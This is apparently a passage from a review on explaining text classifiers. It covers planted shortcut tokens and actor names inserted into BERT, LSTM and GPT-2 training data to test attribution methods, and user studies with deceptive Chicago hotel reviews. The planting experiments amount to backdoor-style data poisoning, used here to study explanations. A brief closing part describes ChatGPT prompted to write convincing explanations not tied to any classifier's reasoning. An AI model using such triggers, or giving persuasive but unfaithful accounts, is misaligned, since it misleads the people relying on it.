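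They used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In the "token in context" version, that token counted only if another special token was present. In the "ordered pair" version, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

Two checks showed that the models used the cues. Models trained with the cues correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing them, while models trained on the original data got 50% of the same texts right, so nothing else in those texts could have predicted the labels.

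The table shows the share of planted tokens that each attribution method ranked at the top for the SST-2 sentences. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads a text in order. "Gradient size" measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation, and "gradient times input" multiplies that sensitivity by the representation.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
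|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient size was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half the tokens in the two-token cues for the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. The figures for integrated gradients use a blank text made of special placeholder tokens. With a blank text of zeros instead, the score for one token in BERT fell from 0.71 to 0.29. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be due to chance.

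These scores are for single texts, and a class list might do better because it averages over many. A planted token that ranks first in 29% of the sentences that contain it could still stand out in an average, because few ordinary words would rank first so often. Bastings and colleagues didn't test this. Averaging would help less with the attention weights in the beer reviews, where the articles' weights were already close to average. Gradient size also has no sign, so a class list based on it can't show whether a word counts for or against the predicted class.

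### Actors' names as cues

An actor's name, like those on the NLTK list, is a more realistic cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into some positive IMDb reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%.

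Weaker associations also had an effect. In one version, each name appeared in about 25 of the 24,862 training reviews, and 80% of those 25 had the matching label. Accuracy on reviews with the opposite label fell by 4 points. With 20 reviews in one class and 5 in the other, the name's z-statistic is 3.0, well below the threshold of about 5 that a large vocabulary requires. A training-label list restricted to significant words would therefore have left out a name that affected the model's predictions.

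LIME separated the planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did, and so did a new method that traces the output of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads that responded to the names, the loss of accuracy shrank from 30 points to 6, which is direct evidence that these heads caused most of the names' effect on accuracy.

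### Whether the planted answer is the right one

A model can reach high accuracy without using everything the researchers planted. In *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a network classified images with planted objects in the center and at the edges with 100% accuracy, but it used only the objects at the edges. A test that assumed the network used all the objects would have penalized an attribution method for correctly ignoring the center. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand, so they know exactly what each network computes. But a handmade network may differ from a trained one in ways that affect the attribution methods.

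This objection is weaker for the beer reviews. Every article in a review is the same word, so the model might use only the first one, but it has to use at least one. Attention to the other 92% of the words would be misleading either way.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. In the dry run, researchers train a similar model that has to use a known feature, then check that the planned method finds it. For a class word list, this would mean planting a word, making the list in the usual way, and seeing where the word ranks. The test model and the cue should resemble the real case as closely as possible, since a method that works on an LSTM may fail on BERT.

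## Studies of what people learn from word lists

A list may correctly name the words a classifier uses and still not help the reader. Researchers have tested whether such lists help people predict a classifier's output on new texts, change its output by editing a text, or do the classifier's task themselves. These are different skills. For example, someone who learns that a spam filter reacts to "free" can get an email past it by leaving the word out, but may still be bad at predicting how the filter will treat other emails, and no better at recognising spam.

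### The Chicago hotel reviews

Much of this research uses 1,600 reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago, collected by Myle Ott and other researchers. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the other half about stays they had only imagined.

People find it very hard to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), participants without any help classified 51.1% of the reviews correctly, compared with 87% for a linear classifier. Other estimates of human accuracy are closer to 60%, and BERT gets about 90%. These reviews are useful for testing explanations because participants can't rely much on what they already know.

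The classifiers' high scores may not carry over to other fake reviews. As with SNLI, paid workers wrote many of the texts for the dataset, so a classifier may have learned how these workers describe a hotel they have never visited. A hotel owner or a language model might write fake reviews quite differently.

### Predicting and changing a model's output

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 participants 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews each, with one test review after every two training reviews. Participants first guessed whether a model had classified a review as genuine or fake. They then edited the review to lower the model's probability for the class it had predicted, and saw the new probability after each edit. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but they couldn't change what the review said about the stay.

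Seven groups of about 25 people took part. Two worked with a logistic regression and five with BERT. During training, some groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation method marked as important, but only after guessing. Nobody saw explanations during the test.

One of the BERT groups also saw a list of 20 words for each class. The list came from a linear student model that Arora and colleagues fitted to BERT's predictions on about 13,700 more TripAdvisor reviews. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of these reviews. The test results were:

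| Model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Predictions flipped | Drop in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | highlights from its weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | highlights from LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | highlights from integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
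| BERT | highlights from the student | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | highlights from the student, plus word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

People who saw the list flipped more of BERT's predictions than those who saw no explanation. Arora and colleagues estimate the gain at 18.7 percentage points (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6), after allowing for differences between sets of reviews. But the list didn't make people any better at guessing BERT's predictions. The figures for correct guesses also include the training reviews.

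Editing a review to flip a model's prediction requires much less knowledge than guessing the prediction. Suppose a linear model's weights for the words in a review add up to 0.5 toward "fake", including 0.6 from "my". Someone who knows only that "my" counts toward "fake" can flip the prediction by deleting it. To guess the original prediction, they would also need to know roughly what the other words add up to. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could predict the output of a property-price model with two features but not one with eight. A list of 40 words has far more than eight features and still leaves out most of the vocabulary.

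The list seems to have helped beyond the highlights shown with it. Participants who saw the same highlights without the list flipped 21.3% of predictions, and the estimated gain over no explanation was 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. The list may also have been easier to remember. In the test, which had no explanations, the group that had seen the list kept about three-quarters of its training advantage, while the group that had seen only the student's highlights kept about half. No group saw the list without highlights, so the experiment doesn't show how well a list works by itself.

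About one edit in five used a word from the list, in both training and test. Some of those edits would probably have happened anyway, because a participant can delete a listed word without noticing it on the list.

The list came from BERT's predictions, and no group saw a list made from the training labels. BERT learned from the labelled hotel reviews, so such a list might well have included many of the same words. It might have helped participants just as much, but this experiment didn't test that.

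The 88.2% agreement is not very strong evidence for the student's list either, because nearly all the extra TripAdvisor reviews may have been genuine. The edits are better evidence, because they changed the output of BERT itself.

With the logistic regression, highlights from the model's exact weights helped a great deal while people could see them. Participants with highlights flipped 36.7% of predictions during training, compared with 8.2% for those without, but the difference almost disappeared in the test. There, participants who had trained with highlights lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more than those who had trained without them. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 0.05 level, although the interval they report runs from −0.2 to 6.0. They didn't test whether a word list would have helped people remember more about this model.

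People also follow explanations that don't help them. Participants in the LIME group made 67% of their first substitutions in each review on the top fifth of highlighted words, the highest share in any group. Yet they lowered BERT's confidence slightly less than people who saw no explanation, although the difference could be due to chance. A developer who saw users acting on the highlights might wrongly conclude that the highlights were helping.

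### Learning to recognise fake reviews

Lai and Tan tested whether explanations help people classify reviews. Each participant classified 20 reviews with one of several kinds of help. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing which class each favored, improved accuracy only slightly. Showing the classifier's prediction raised accuracy to 61.9%, and showing both the prediction and the highlights raised it to 72.5%.

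That last figure is mostly a result of copying. Participants who saw both gave the same answer as the classifier 78.7% of the time. If they had followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have been:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

Their actual score was only about one point higher, so there is little sign that the highlights helped them spot the classifier's mistakes. Highlighting random words also made people follow the classifier more often (73.4% of the time) than showing the prediction alone did, so even a meaningless explanation increased their trust.

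Relying more on a classifier helps people when it is much more accurate than they are, but harms their decisions when it is wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that feature-based explanations didn't improve people's decisions compared with working alone, and led them to rely too much on wrong predictions. Showing similar examples reduced this overreliance, and people who saw them did better than either people or the AI alone. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, similar reviews helped slightly less than highlights when participants also saw the prediction.

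Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried teaching people before the task instead. Their 480 participants either had no training or went through one of five short tutorials. One tutorial gave guidelines from research papers, such as that fake reviews mention things outside the hotel, like a husband or a vacation, and that genuine ones say more about room layout. Three others showed ten training reviews with their labels and highlighted words in red for fake or green for genuine. The last combined guidelines and examples.

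After any of the tutorials, people classified about 60% of new reviews correctly without further help. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples were significantly better than no training. People's opinions of a tutorial were a poor guide to how much it had taught them. The combined tutorial was the most popular, with 90% of participants calling it useful, but its improvement over no training was only borderline significant.

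A second group of 480 people took the combined tutorial, and most of them also had help during the task. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, while highlights in a single color made no significant difference. Adding the classifier's prediction to the red and green highlights didn't help significantly either. People may already have been able to work out the prediction from the colors, since a review with mostly dark red words was probably labeled fake by the classifier. Much of the improvement may again come from people following the classifier.

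In a third experiment, highlights from the linear classifier helped people more than highlights from BERT, although BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%). Arora and colleagues similarly found that highlights from a linear student model were more useful than LIME's. Words may be easier to learn when each has one fixed weight than when their scores change from review to review.

Lai and colleagues also interviewed 16 engineering students as they worked through a tutorial. Of the 12 who saw highlighted examples, seven relied on memorizing words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the words pointed to one class or the other, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember.

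### Why "Chicago" suggests a fake review

Lai and colleagues give a plausible reason why "Chicago" predicts fake reviews, which is that people imagining a stay mention the city because they can't name specific places nearby. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, suggest instead that fake reviews promote a hotel by giving its full name, which often includes the city. Both explanations predict the same word counts. Being asked to write about Chicago hotels may also have put the word in the workers' minds, as the SNLI instructions may have done with "animals" and "outdoors".

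Qu and colleagues asked whether language models could find the broader patterns behind such words. They trained a logistic regression ten times on different parts of the Chicago reviews and kept the words that were among the 25 strongest for their class every time. This left 16 words for genuine reviews and 14 for fake ones. They had removed stop words first, so the list couldn't include "my" or "I", which Lai and colleagues' linear classifier associated with fake reviews.

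They then asked four language models what might explain the 30 words, and combined the answers into nine patterns, including these:

| Words | Proposed pattern |
|---|---|
| hotel, Chicago, millennium | fake reviews use general terms and well-known names |
| husband, vacation, staying, experience | fake reviews use family roles or staged stories |
| small, large, quiet, bathroom, floor, breakfast | genuine reviews describe specific, checkable features |
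| rate, priceline | genuine reviews mention prices and booking sites |

Qu and colleagues tested the patterns by having the same language models classify the reviews with and without them. The patterns raised accuracy for all four models, by between 2 and 4.5 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 69.6%, still far below the logistic regression's 88% F-measure. Without the patterns, the models' accuracy was already between 55% and 67%, although the paper describes them as no better than chance. Their F-measures were low because they rarely called a review fake.

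A further test suggests that the content of the patterns mattered, and that they didn't help just by making the models call more reviews fake. When Haiku proposed patterns from its general knowledge, without seeing the words, those patterns also made it call more reviews fake, but its accuracy fell from 66.9% with no patterns to 59.9%. Patterns based on 60 sample reviews gave 62.7%. The word list therefore led to better patterns than either of these sources. However, the words and the test reviews came from the same collection, so the gains don't show how well the patterns would work on reviews from other collections.

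Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier that used only single words got 74.0% right, one that used only the patterns got 71.7%, and one that used both got 77.9%. They conclude that the patterns transfer better than the words. This is true by F-measure, but by accuracy the patterns alone did slightly worse than the words and helped only when combined with them.

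The way they measured the patterns also makes the result harder to interpret. For each pattern, they asked a language model to write a hotel review that fits it, and calculated the probability the model assigned to the actual review as a response. That probability falls as a review gets longer and also depends on how predictable the writing is, so some of the benefit could come from length or style. Including the probability under a neutral request for a hotel review would have helped separate these effects.

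In a logistic regression trained on the reviews from the other cities, the cities' own names were among the strongest signs of a fake. The habit of naming the city therefore isn't specific to Chicago, though this doesn't show why the writers had it.

The original classifier counts words, so it would treat "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review even if the writer were comparing a New York hotel with one in Chicago. None of these tests shows that it detects the patterns. Qu and colleagues accept this and treat the patterns as hypotheses about the data. The patterns may be more useful than the word for recognising fake reviews in another city, but anyone who wants to fool the classifier needs to know about the word.

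There is some evidence that people benefit from the patterns. Qu and colleagues briefly report an experiment in which 220 people tried to detect fake reviews without a classifier's help. Those given the patterns did significantly better than those given only the words. Qu and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had judged reviews with both kinds of explanation. The highlighted words alone confused all eight, who tended to invent speculative reasons for them that differed from person to person. With the patterns, they reasoned more generally about the writing.

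Seven of the eight participants accepted the patterns that matched their ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. Qu and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But people judge these reviews poorly when they rely on their own ideas, so a pattern that contradicts those ideas may be the most useful one to learn.

Some surprising words are easier to explain. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines words like "problems", which can indicate a favorable review because people write "no problems". In a study with 300 people, the paper's methods effectively detected and explained such words. Showing the neighboring words is enough to explain "problems", but not "Chicago", because the reason "Chicago" is predictive isn't visible in the sentence.

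### Explanations that people prefer

Many user studies ask people what they think of an explanation instead of testing what they can do with it. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared global and local explanations of text classifiers and found that the global ones satisfied users more but were less practical. The lower practicality is plausible for word lists, which may include none of the words in the review a reader has to judge.

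Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, started from how people already judge product reviews. The ten people they interviewed trusted short reviews in plain language and reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They were suspicious of long, detailed reviews, contradictions, repeated recommendations and photos that looked professional. A list of single words would show hardly any of these cues.

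Some of these ideas also conflict with the Chicago data, where concrete detail about rooms and locations is a sign of a genuine review. These ideas may work better for other kinds of fake review, but the interviews can't show this. Several participants described being fooled by fakes written in simple language.

The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and explained its answers in everyday language. In one example, it called a review fake partly because the writer described the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The researchers then showed 166 people six reviews, each with a written explanation and a version with highlighted words. The written explanations did better than the highlighted versions on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions.

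Most of the estimated correlations between these five ratings were above 0.9, and the one between understandability and satisfaction was 0.99, so participants may mainly have been expressing one overall preference. The study didn't measure whether the explanations made people more accurate.

The ratings also cannot show which explanation was more faithful. The highlights came from a separate classifier, and the instructions for ChatGPT were not meant to reproduce any classifier's reasoning. One of them asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". Naveed and colleagues argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. Even if they are right, an explanation written to convince can be just as convincing when the classification is wrong. The participants never saw an explanation of a wrong classification, because ChatGPT had classified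 all six reviews correctly.
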